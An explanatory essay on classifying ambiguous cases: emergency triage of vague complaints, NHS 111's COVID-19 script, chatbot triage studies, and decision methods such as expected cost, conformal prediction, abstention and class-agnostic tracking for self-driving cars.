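Researchers at University Hospital Basel ran the best-known study of patients with non-specific complaints. *Drug-related emergency department visits by elderly patients presenting with non-specific complaints* reports that from May 2007 to April 2009, staff screened every adult at ESI level 2 or 3 who had not come in with an injury. An expert panel settled each diagnosis after 30 days of follow-up. In the first results, Nemec and colleagues (2010) reported that 59 percent of the patients with non-specific complaints had a serious condition and that 6 percent died within 30 days.

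That is a high rate of serious illness, but the study included no one whom a nurse had put at level 4 or 5, so it can't show how often nurses undertriage such patients to those levels.

The systematic review *Nonspecific complaints in the emergency department* concludes with moderate certainty that nurses undertriage patients with such complaints, and cites a rate of 26 percent from a study by Rutschmann and colleagues. It also concludes, with high certainty, that these patients are more likely to die in hospital.

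*Serious conditions among patients with non-specific chief complaints in the pre-hospital setting* followed 3,780 such patients whom Stockholm ambulances took to hospital in 2013. Their median age was 77, and 35.3 percent had a serious condition. Of those with a serious condition, 20.2 percent died within 30 days. Patients with vague complaints often have normal vital signs, so the last ESI question, which checks vital signs to catch danger whatever the complaint, may miss those who are seriously ill.

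A study from Bern found partly different results. *Non-specific complaints at emergency department presentation result in unclear diagnoses* compared 165 patients who had non-specific complaints with 546 who had specific ones. The first group stayed in hospital longer and received vaguer diagnoses, but the two groups did not differ in initial severity, as judged partly by triage category. The paper also reports no higher mortality in the first group, although 7.3 percent of those patients died (about 12), compared with 3.7 percent of the second group (about 20). There were too few deaths to rule out a real difference. The study included only patients whom doctors had admitted, so it missed anyone they wrongly sent home.

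Bingisser and Nickel (2018), in *Comment to*, a letter from the Basel group, object that the Bern raters classified complaints after the fact and knew the outcomes. Nonspecific complaints are also hard to define, because the category consists of whatever is not specific. Bingisser and Nickel (2020), in *How should nonspecific complaints be defined?*, list earlier names for it, including "homecare impossible" and "atypical symptoms", and criticise the systematic review for mixing definitions. Kemp, Mertanen and colleagues (2021), in *A common definition should be used in future studies of NSC*, reply that they widened their search because other researchers had used different names. The rates of 59 and 35 percent therefore come from differently selected groups.

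The Manchester Triage System's residual chart, "unwell adult", sorts patients less well than the specific charts. Brutschin, Kogej and colleagues (2021), in *The presentational flow chart "unwell adult" of the Manchester Triage System*, measured how well the assigned urgency level predicted death in hospital. The AUROC was 0.68 for "unwell adult" and 0.83 for the other charts. For intensive care admission among patients aged 65 or over, it was 0.63 for "unwell adult" and 0.81 for the others.

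Patients on the "unwell adult" chart differed significantly from other patients, so part of the gap may be due to the patients rather than the chart. If weak patients are harder to judge, a better list of discriminators would help only a little.

Death rates among patients in the least urgent class also differ between schemes. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, quotes rates of 0.8 percent for ESI, 6.3 percent for Manchester and 12.4 percent for a Dutch standard. Van Wegen and colleagues, who made the comparison, suggest that ESI separates patients better. But their study was observational, so differences between the hospitals' patients could explain some of the gap.

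There is fairly strong evidence that patients with vague complaints are often seriously ill, and moderate evidence that nurses undertriage them. It is less clear whether treating these patients as urgent regardless of complaint would save lives, because the studies observed existing practice without testing an alternative.

### A separate script for COVID-19

In March 2020, England's telephone advice line, NHS 111, began running two category schemes side by side. On ordinary calls, trained advisers without clinical qualifications used software called NHS Pathways, which guided them to ask about life-threatening symptoms first, then milder ones. A new Covid-19 Response Service had a much shorter script. Callers chose between the services from a recorded menu.

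*NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic* is an investigation report by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), then England's health safety watchdog. It follows four people who called NHS 111 that spring and later died. Three had diabetes and one had multiple sclerosis.

The COVID-19 script had no question about existing illnesses. It sent callers to a clinician only if they were so ill that they had stopped all their usual daily activities. A diabetic caller and an otherwise healthy caller with the same cough would have received the same advice, although doctors already suspected that diabetes made the disease more dangerous. The NHS updated the script's list of symptoms but never added such a question.

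This is a clear gap in a category scheme, but HSIB's evidence doesn't show that it caused the four deaths. Most of the calls went through the ordinary service, which was supposed to take other illnesses into account. HSIB found no evidence that reaching one service instead of the other changed the advice. Clinicians who called the patients back also told them to stay at home. NHS 111 was also overwhelmed, receiving about 3 million calls in March 2020 and answering around half of them.

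The recordings show how forced answers can lose information. An adviser asked Ali, a 66-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure, whether he had a condition that could make an infection very serious. He said that it was possible and that he didn't know what to say. He could answer only after the adviser gave him examples.

Dr C, a 45-year-old with diabetes, told a clinician that his breathing was sometimes laboured but that he wouldn't say he had to fight for breath. The clinician wrote "No difficulties in breathing" and recorded a chest infection, although Dr C had said he thought he had coronavirus. His breathing was between the two available answers, and the clinician chose the less serious one.

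The label was correct for all four patients, who died of COVID-19, but the short script could not represent the combination of COVID-19 and an existing illness. On May 11, 2020, the ordinary service moved its COVID-19 questions into its standard triage, so its callers with COVID-19 symptoms went through the full range of questions.

An NHS spokesperson defended the two services, saying they had referred more than half a million patients for further clinical assessment, according to the BBC's *Covid vulnerable not always assessed by NHS 111 early in pandemic*. HSIB asked how many callers with underlying conditions had reached a clinician but did not get usable figures, so its report does not show how common the four patients' experience was.

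### Written rules and learned classes

Nobody trained a classifier to produce the schemes described so far. People wrote the rules, even where software applies them.

| System | Source of the rules | Who or what assigns the level or class |
|---|---|---|
| ESI | Clinicians | Nurse |
| Manchester | Clinicians | Nurse |
| NHS Pathways | Clinicians | Software, from answers that an adviser enters |
| COVID-19 script | Government advisers | Adviser following the script |
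| Medical image classifier | Labelled images | Neural network |
| Health chatbot | Text and feedback in training | Language model |

A learned system can have an undocumented gap. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) described one kind in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In hidden stratification, one label covers subgroups on which a classifier performs very differently.

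Their best-known example is a network that looks for pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87. A radiologist then marked which patients already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Most of the positive images in the test showed a drain, so the overall figure mainly reflected patients whose condition doctors had already found.

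The pneumothorax class was too broad for the job. Untreated cases clearly belong to it, so this failure didn't come from inputs falling between categories. Later the same year, Sohoni and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *No Subclass Left Behind*. They grouped training images by their features to find likely subgroups, then trained the network to improve on the subgroups where it performed worst. The method needs no extra labels, but it can't find a subgroup that the network's features don't separate.

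In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) studied how to detect skin conditions that a classifier hadn't seen in training. Their classifier was trained to recognize 26 common conditions. They split 199 rarer ones between training and testing, so every rare condition in the test was new to the classifier. They gave each rare training condition its own class rather than grouping them all as "other", then added up the probabilities of these classes to decide whether an image was unfamiliar. This detected new conditions better than a single "other" class did.

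"Unseen" classes work poorly on inputs unlike their training examples, but rare skin conditions probably resemble one another enough to avoid this problem. This study, like the X-ray study, used stored images, so neither measured harm to patients.

### Chatbots and simulated patients

A chatbot that answers in prose has no fixed list of conditions and can discuss two complaints together. But most tests of chatbots' triage advice use a fixed list of urgency levels. They also use invented patients, so their error rates do not measure how many people chatbots have harmed.

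OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health assistant for consumers, on January 7, 2026, and the first large test of its triage advice appeared on February 23, as NDTV reported. Ramaswamy and colleagues, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 short cases and ran each in 16 versions, for 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

- **A:** monitor at home.
- **B:** see a doctor in the next few weeks.
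- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- **D:** go to an emergency department now.

In epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), ChatGPT did worst at the two ends of the urgency scale, correctly triaging 35 percent of non-urgent cases and 48 percent of emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke. When a case included someone playing down the symptoms, its advice shifted markedly towards less urgent care.

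Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, showed that the emergency figure is based on only four of the 60 cases, the ones with D as their sole right answer: two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health undertriaged these cases in 33 of its 64 answers, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma.

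They then gave all 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. They varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answers. A doctor checked that the versions written in a patient's own words kept the same facts and urgency, and two language models converted free-text answers to letter choices.

| Wording and answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Undertriage, four emergencies |
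|---|---|---|
| Original wording, forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The 50 percent undertriage rate is less alarming in light of the answers themselves. Every undertriaged answer in that row was scored C. For the asthma case without measurements, the models uniformly advised the patient to be seen that day, within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department. The scale has no letter for "today", which falls between C and D, so the judges had to round the advice and chose C.

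Many of the answers were also conditional. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones, and to go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges were told to score only the main recommendation, so they could also score this plan as a C. Across all 60 cases, 60 percent of free-text answers depended on something the patient had yet to report.

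Requiring models to answer with a letter does not always make them look better. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 chose it in 4 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models chose it every time in both formats.

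The errors on emergencies were therefore both at an extreme and at a boundary, because D is the end of the scale and the wrong answers were one step away. The marking may also partly explain why results were weaker at the ends of the scale than in the middle. In the 24 borderline cases out of 60, either of two neighbouring letters counted as right, so a random guess would succeed half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in the other cases. The emergency figure used only cases with a single right answer.

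Missing information had a clearer effect. In free text, the six models were right 84.7 percent of the time when a case included measurements or test results and 72.6 percent when it had only symptoms and history. Fraile Navarro and colleagues do not separate patients with one complaint from patients with several, so their results can't show whether having several complaints makes a case harder.

The answers counted as correct are also open to dispute. A doctor reviewed 15 of the hardest answers and chose an urgency level within the official range for only six. The same doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, and only one doctor reviewed it, but the results suggest that some of the measured error is disagreement about where the boundary lies.

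In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to go for care. On their own, the chatbots tested named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2 percent, no better than a control group. The models date from 2024. The drop in accuracy when people use the chatbots is a separate problem from the categories, and a single-message test would miss it.

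### The case for forcing a category

Fixed levels let staff act quickly. In an example from the Emergency Nurses Association, a triage nurse asks for a bed "for a level-1 patient", and the nurse in charge understands without hearing the details. Simple schemes are also quick to teach. The Covid-19 Response Service started in just under a week and recruited nearly 6,000 advisers, which it could hardly have done if each had needed to learn all of NHS Pathways. Its short script left out other illnesses, but a longer one would have lengthened calls on lines where half the calls were already going unanswered.

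The chatbot results partly support this argument. With the patient's wording, the six models were more accurate when they had to choose a letter than when they wrote freely. The format may have changed their advice or only made it easier to score, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Nurses also make many triage mistakes, some of them similar to the chatbots'. In the Kaiser study, they put nearly half of the most critically ill patients at level 2 when they belonged at level 1, and the chatbots' answers on emergencies were also one step too low. The error rates aren't comparable, because Sax and colleagues judged nurses by what happened to real patients, while the chatbot studies used written cases and an answer key. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji judges that clinicians are still better at real triage. Software may do better in a supporting role. Sax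 and colleagues cite an electronic triage system that separated patients in the middle levels better than ESI did.

If nurses moved every doubtful patient up a level, the levels would no longer help staff decide whom to see first. Level 3 accounted for 61 percent of the Kaiser visits. If nurses had assigned all of those patients to level 2, about four in five visits would have been in the top two levels.

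## Acting on several possible classes at once

A nurse who can't tell whether a patient's chest pain comes from the heart or the stomach can still order an ECG at once, because a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary test. Software can also act without settling on one class if the classifier passes on the probability of every class instead of only the most likely class, and if someone has stated how bad each mistake would be.

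### The expected-cost rule

For each available action, the system multiplies the cost of that action under each class by the probability of the class, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the lowest total:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, C(a, c).$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $c$, and $C(a, c)$ is the average cost of action $a$ when the class is $c$.

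In an invented example, a car detects an object beside its lane and has to continue or brake. A collision counts as a loss of 100 and needless braking as a loss of 5. Each figure in the last column is the product of the two figures before it, multiplied by 100.

| Class | Probability | Chance of entering the car's path | Share of the cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
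| Bicycle | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.60 | 12.0 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 18.4 |

A system that acts on the top class treats the object as a vehicle. Continuing then has an expected cost of 0.02 × 100, or 2, which is less than 5, so the car continues. Averaged over all four classes, the expected cost of continuing is 18.4, so the car brakes. (This assumes that braking prevents the collision, and it charges 5 for every stop. Charging only for the stops that turn out to be needless would lower the 5 to about 4.1.)

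Almost two thirds of the expected cost comes from the pedestrian class, which is only the third most likely. The average also changes much less when the most likely label keeps switching. If the probabilities for vehicle and bicycle swap, the top-class cost jumps from 2 to 10 and the car switches from continuing to braking. The averaged cost rises only from 18.4 to 20, and the car brakes in both cases.

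### When the numbers are wrong

In this example, the car should brake whenever the object has more than a 5 percent chance of entering its path. If the object is either a vehicle or a pedestrian, a pedestrian probability of just over 5 percent is enough to justify braking. Errors in small probabilities can therefore change the action, and softmax probabilities often don't match real frequencies. Suppose that 10 percent of objects like this one are pedestrians and the rest are vehicles, but the network gives "pedestrian" only 3 percent. The system calculates an expected cost of 3.7 for continuing, so the car doesn't brake, although the true figure is 7.8. Accuracy wouldn't reveal the error, because "vehicle" is the most likely class under both sets of probabilities and is right 90 percent of the time.

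The decision depends just as much on the forecasts of where each object will move. If the software predicts, much as Uber's did, that "other" objects and pedestrians away from a crosswalk will stay out of the car's path, the expected cost falls to 3.4 and the car continues, even though the software has averaged over every class.

Somebody also has to choose the penalty for each mistake. If engineers worry about rear-end collisions and set the penalty for needless braking at 20, continuing, at 18.4, becomes the action with the lower penalty. A realistic table would also give hitting a pedestrian a far higher penalty than hitting a parked van. *H²EDL* (2026), a paper on classifiers with nested classes, similarly points out that in medicine, ordinary accuracy counts calling a melanoma benign as no worse than confusing two kinds of mole.

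A network with too little relevant training may have no basis for an exact probability. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, developed a network that can put weight on a set of classes, such as "bicycle or pedestrian", without dividing it between them. Suppose it puts 0.5 on "vehicle" and 0.5 on that pair. With the chances in the table, the object's chance of entering the path is then between 6 percent (if all the pair's weight goes to "bicycle") and 31 percent (if it all goes to "pedestrian"). The whole range is above 5 percent, so the car should brake. With 0.9 on "vehicle" and 0.1 on the pair, the range is 2.8 to 7.8 percent, so the designer has to decide whether the car should act on the worst case.

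Manchingal reports that the network detected unfamiliar inputs better than traditional approaches did. The thesis applies the network to classifying the weather for autonomous racing, a task quite different from deciding when to brake.

### A broader class

Many systems can't carry a full list of probabilities through to the action, or have a person at the end who wants a readable answer. One option is to answer less specifically. In 2012, Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets*, arranged classes in a hierarchy, so that a dog is also an animal and an entity, and counted any of these answers as correct. A correct answer earns a reward equal to the information it gives:

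$$r_v = \log_2 N - \log_2 n_v,$$

where $N$ is the number of specific classes and $n_v$ is the number that fall under answer $v$. With four specific classes (dog, bird, car and boat), "dog" earns 2, "animal" earns 1 and "entity" earns 0.

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and get a probability for each specific class.
2. Add these up to get a probability for each broader class.
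3. Choose the answer with the highest value of $(r_v + \lambda)\,p(v \mid x)$, where $\lambda$ is a bonus for being right.
4. Adjust $\lambda$ on separate images until the answers just reach the required accuracy.

Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.5 for dog, 0.4 for bird and 0.1 for the two vehicles together. As $\lambda$ rises, the answer becomes safer and less useful:

| $\lambda$ | Dog (0.5) | Animal (0.9) | Entity (1.0) | Answer |
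|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | Dog |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Animal |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 | Entity |

Deng and colleagues proved that if the probabilities vary enough from image to image, this search finds the most informative classifier that meets the accuracy target. The target is an average over all images, so the classifier may still do badly on a rare kind of image.

On a set of 1,000 classes, an ordinary classifier was right 41.5 percent of the time. With a target accuracy of 90 percent, a classifier that could also choose broader classes gave a specific class for 28 percent of images, a broader class for 55 percent, and "entity", an uninformative label, for 17 percent. A second test used a smaller set and left five classes, including German shepherds and ambulances, out of the training data. The new classifier often assigned images of these unfamiliar classes to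 a correct broader class, which an ordinary classifier could not do.

Current networks are far more accurate, and broader answers still help them. In *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery*, Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues (2026) used a five-level hierarchy of 34 classes. Their classifier gives the most specific answer for which its confidence is at least 0.6, and its accuracy ranged from 80 to 99 percent depending on the level. They left out 740 of their 2,541 videos because they showed more than one specimen, so the result doesn't cover composite cases. In tests on pictures of aircraft, *H²EDL* reports that 46.2 percent of its classifier's wrong answers still named the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9 percent for an ordinary classifier of about equal accuracy.

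For a car, the classifier's answer depends heavily on how the hierarchy groups the classes. In the driving example, a scheme that groups vehicles with bicycles gives "wheeled vehicle" a probability of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier would give that answer and drop the possibility of a pedestrian, which carries most of the risk. A scheme that groups bicycles with pedestrians gives that pair only 0.45, so the classifier would have to move up to "road user", at 0.90. That answer includes the pedestrian, but it helps only if the car can sensibly predict what an unspecified road user will do.

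### A set of classes

Conformal prediction avoids the need for a hierarchy by returning a list of possible classes. The usual version works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave the correct class.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold.
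4. For a new input, list every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.82, the list contains every class with a probability of at least 0.18, which in the driving example are vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian. If the score is 0.78, the cutoff is 0.22 and the list no longer includes pedestrian.

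The guarantee is that the list contains the correct class at least 90 percent of the time:

$$P(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds however poor the network is, because a poor network produces longer lists. But it requires new inputs to come from the same source as the examples set aside, which may not be true when a car moves to another city. It also requires each input to have a correct class among the system's classes. An object that fits no class has no correct class, and for a person pushing a bicycle, a list of "pedestrian, bicycle" means one or the other, not both.

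The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose 2 percent of the objects a car encounters are of some rare kind, and its lists are right for 92 percent of everything else. Overall coverage is still about 90.2 percent if the lists are wrong about every rare object.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found a less extreme version of this in photographs of 1,081 plant species. They compared three ways of making lists with an overall coverage of 90 percent:

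| Method | Average length of list | Species covered less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 180 |
| Separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

Separate thresholds guarantee 90 percent coverage for every species, but a list of 780 plants is too long to use. The lists are this long because rare species have few examples for setting a threshold. With fewer than nine, the formula in step 3 gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, so the method has to include the species every time. The adjustment in the middle row divides each species' probability by how common the species is, which makes rare ones more likely to appear. That seems worth one extra name per list, though 180 species still have poor coverage.

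*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) provides a guarantee between the two extremes. It applies to the average of the classes' coverage rates, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Designers can also give extra weight to the classes they care about most, as a driving company could for pedestrians. Some classes can still fall well below the average. None of these methods protects a group that has no class of its own. If annotators have labelled people pushing bicycles "pedestrian", good coverage of pedestrians overall can hide poor coverage of people pushing bicycles.

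Researchers have also combined lists with hierarchies. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that returns a single broader class and another that can return several. Both reached the required coverage on standard datasets. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that replaces specific classes with a broader one, such as three kinds of sandwich with "sandwich", when that makes the list more compact. In a preliminary study, people preferred such lists.

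A car can act on a list of possible classes by preparing for the most dangerous one. If the list is vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian, the car assumes a 60 percent chance of a crossing and brakes. But an error rate of 10 percent is much too high if the class missing from the list is often "pedestrian". A lower error rate makes the lists longer, and a car that prepares for the most dangerous class on a long list will brake for almost everything. The list also leaves out the probabilities, which the expected-cost rule would have used to distinguish a likely pedestrian from an unlikely one.

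### Declining to answer

The classifier can also abstain and pass the case to somebody else. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the basic rule. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. If every error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $d$, the classifier should abstain when its highest class probability is below $1 - d$. With $d = 0.3$, it needs a probability of at least 0.7 to answer.

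The object in the driving example reaches only 0.45, so by this version of the rule the classifier should abstain. But abstaining is unnecessary there, because braking has a loss of 5 whatever the object is. Asking somebody would be worthwhile only if the loss from asking were less than 5, including the risk while the car waited. Abstention is more useful when every available action could be a serious mistake. Suppose a photograph has a 60 percent chance of breaking a platform's rules, and that wrongly removing it and wrongly keeping it each have a loss of 10. Removing it has an expected loss of 4 and keeping it has one of 6, so a human review with a loss of 1 is well worth it.

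Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold is no longer the best choice when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

The rule as stated gives abstention a fixed cost, as though the person on the other end were equally good at every case. Learning to defer drops that assumption. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, compare three strategies:

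- Selective prediction, the closest to Chow's rule, defers when the classifier's highest probability is too low.
- Compare Confidence trains a second model to predict human errors, and uses the difference between the two models' confidence to decide who should answer.
- Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together.

If a classifier has a 70 percent chance of being right about a blurred X-ray and a radiologist has a 60 percent chance, deferring to the radiologist makes an error more likely, even though the classifier is uncertain.

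Deferral can take up a lot of people's time. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide which cases go to which expert. Its system sent 49 to 64 percent of images to people in tests on everyday objects and skin lesions, and the trained systems it was compared with mostly sent more. The experts also made mistakes, and even the best one was right only 81 percent of the time on skin lesions, compared with about 99 percent on everyday objects.

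### Reviewers' load and attention

Even a low rate of abstention produces a lot of work at scale. If a platform handles a million posts a day and defers 10 percent of them, reviewers get 100,000 posts a day. At 30 seconds each, those take about 830 hours to review, or just over a hundred eight-hour shifts. The moderation and triage queues described earlier were already under this kind of pressure.

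The deferred cases are also unrepresentative of the whole. When Pesenti and colleagues set three systems to defer about 10 percent of chest X-rays, the systems deferred between 38 and 48 percent of those showing a collapsed lung, a condition present in only 3 percent of the training images. This changes the mix of cases that the human reviewer sees, though a hospital may want a person to read the rare, serious ones.

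To find out whether that matters, the same researchers had 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Some people got an even mix, while others got 90 percent of one kind. People correctly identified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies in an even mix and 62 percent when 90 percent of the pictures were smooth. They seem to have expected more variety, because they were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical ones.

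This is the reverse of a better-known effect in airport screening, where people miss dangerous objects because they are rare. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so radiologists might do better. It would also be easy to warn reviewers that their cases may be lopsided, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest. Still, the result undermines the common assumption in this research that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases the system sends.

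People may also be less careful with the cases that a system doesn't flag. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by attaching expressions of doubt to an AI system's answers. When all of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones were flagged this way, people accepted 34 percent of the wrong answers instead of 59 percent, and their acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. When the system chose which answers to flag, 69 percent of those it flagged were wrong. Acceptance of the correct answers it flagged fell from 87 to 49 percent, and acceptance of the wrong answers it missed rose from 56 to 62 percent.

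The overall differences in that second condition were not statistically significant, so the rise may be due to chance. But it fits what happened in Tempe, where the operator had stopped watching for failures the car gave no warning of. A system that abstains on most hard cases could leave people less prepared for the rest.

### Delay

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic signals on major roads. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the slow responses added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park.

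Abstention had worked on ordinary days because the cars were mostly uncertain for unrelated reasons, but the power failure made them all uncertain about the same thing at once. Suppose 20 people each answer two requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes for an answer. The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule should therefore rise with the current waiting time, so that cars don't keep adding to the queue as readily as before. At some point, a car should follow its own rule for dark signals instead of asking.

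A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may need to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each request separately. Waymo later began giving its cars more information about regional outages, so the cars presumably need to ask staff less often. Koopman wanted more than that, arguing in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

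### When nobody can answer in time

Even if a remote helper could see the road within five seconds, a car at 45 mph would travel about 100 metres in that time, more than twice the distance it needs to stop. A person can therefore help a car that has already stopped at a dark traffic signal or a closed lane, but remote help is too slow for a car approaching an unidentified object at speed. When the system declines to classify such an object, the car must immediately take an action it can carry out by itself.

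That action can be milder than a full stop. Suppose the car in the driving example can also slow down slightly, which carries a penalty of 1 and halves the expected penalty from a collision. If the object's chance of entering the path is $q$, the expected penalty is $100q$ for continuing, $1 + 50q$ for slowing and 5 for braking. Slowing has the lowest expected penalty when $q$ is between 2 and 8 percent. It also gives the sensors time to record more of the object's positions before the car has to decide again.

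## Sensing and braking that do not depend on the class

Slowing down gives a car time to record more of an object's positions, but that helps only if the software keeps those positions when the label changes. Uber's software discarded them until the company changed it after the crash. Designers can also map occupied space without classifying what occupies it, predict how much harm a collision would do, or add a separate braking system. Each option has a drawback, often more braking for harmless things.

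### Tracks that survive a change of label

A typical tracker repeats four steps for each camera frame or lidar scan:

1. Use each object's past positions to predict where it should be now.
2. Match the new detections to those predictions.
3. Update the position and speed of each matched object.
4. Start a new track for any detection that matches nothing.

Some trackers match a detection only to objects with the same label, so a change of class can break the track at step 2. *CORT* (2024) describes such a tracker for small on-board computers and gives the example of a car that the detector briefly labels a bus. The car's track gets no detection in that frame, so the tracker estimates the car's position with a Kalman filter, which predicts motion from earlier measurements. It also starts a tentative track for the "bus". *CORT* treats this as a minor problem because the filter can bridge a few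 missing detections. That seems right for one bad frame. But if the label alternates for a second or more, as in Tempe, the tracker splits one object's detections between two tracks, and either may lapse.

*Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) describes a tracker that matches detections regardless of their labels, then gives each track its most frequent label. On MOT17, a standard benchmark, it confused one object with another 1,563 times, compared with 2,196 for a leading tracker that matches only within a class. Matching across classes can't explain the improvement, because MOT17 scores only pedestrians.

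A tracker can also follow objects before classifying them. The tracker in *Track, then Decide* (Ošep, Mehner and colleagues, 2017) divides each image into objects without labelling them, tracks their outlines, and classifies each track as a whole only when there is enough information. It performed about as well as the best trackers of its time on cars and pedestrians, and it kept tracking objects it could not classify.

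A tracker that ignores labels can treat two different objects as one. When a pedestrian walks past a parked bicycle, for example, the tracker may attach the bicycle's stationary history to the pedestrian. Designers can reduce this risk by counting a matching label as evidence, along with position and appearance, without requiring a match.

### Several classes on one track

Giving a track its most frequent label stops the flicker but delays the response to a real change. If a cyclist rides for three seconds and then gets off and walks, the track's label changes to "pedestrian" only after more than three seconds of walking.

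A tracker can instead keep a probability for every class and update all of them with each frame. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) does this for animals by multiplying the probabilities from successive frames. With the results scaled to sum to one, the update is

$$P_t(c) = \frac{P_{t-1}(c)\,p_t(c)}{\sum_k P_{t-1}(k)\,p_t(k)},$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$ in the current frame and $P_t(c)$ is the track's running probability. The method then reports only the most probable class, but a car could pass on the whole list and weigh the cost of each possibility.

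The formula assumes that frames are independent given the true class. Suppose a classifier gives vehicle 0.5, bicycle 0.3 and pedestrian 0.2 in the first frame, and the vehicle and bicycle scores swap with each new frame. After two frames, the track's probability for pedestrian is 0.12. After ten, it is below 0.001, even though every frame gave pedestrian 0.2. Successive frames look alike, so the tracker is counting much the same evidence ten times. Averaging the scores across frames would keep pedestrian at 0.2.

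Multiplication also assumes that the true class never changes. If the classifier gives "cyclist" 0.9 for 30 frames and then gives "pedestrian" 0.9, it takes another 30 frames to return to even odds. Designers can fix this by assuming a small chance, say 1 percent per frame, that the object has changed class. The odds are then even after two frames. Two or three bad frames in a row can also change the most probable class, but this is tolerable if the system keeps its record of the object's position and speed throughout.

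### Occupied and free space

An occupancy grid divides the area around a car into cells and gives each one a probability of containing something. Mahjourian, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Occupancy Flow Fields for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*, added motion to such a grid. Their network, developed largely at Waymo, works as follows:

1. It takes the recent positions and speeds of nearby road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights.
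2. It covers an area 80 metres square with 400 by 400 cells, each 20 cm wide.
3. For ten intervals over the next six seconds, it predicts the probability that something will occupy each cell.
4. For each cell, it also predicts an arrow pointing back to where the occupant would have been one interval earlier.
5. Following the arrows back to the present shows which object could end up in a given cell.

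The arrows point backwards so that they can show more than one possible future for the same car. A car at a junction may go straight or make a U-turn, and the future cells on both paths can point back to it, whereas a single forward arrow could show only one path.

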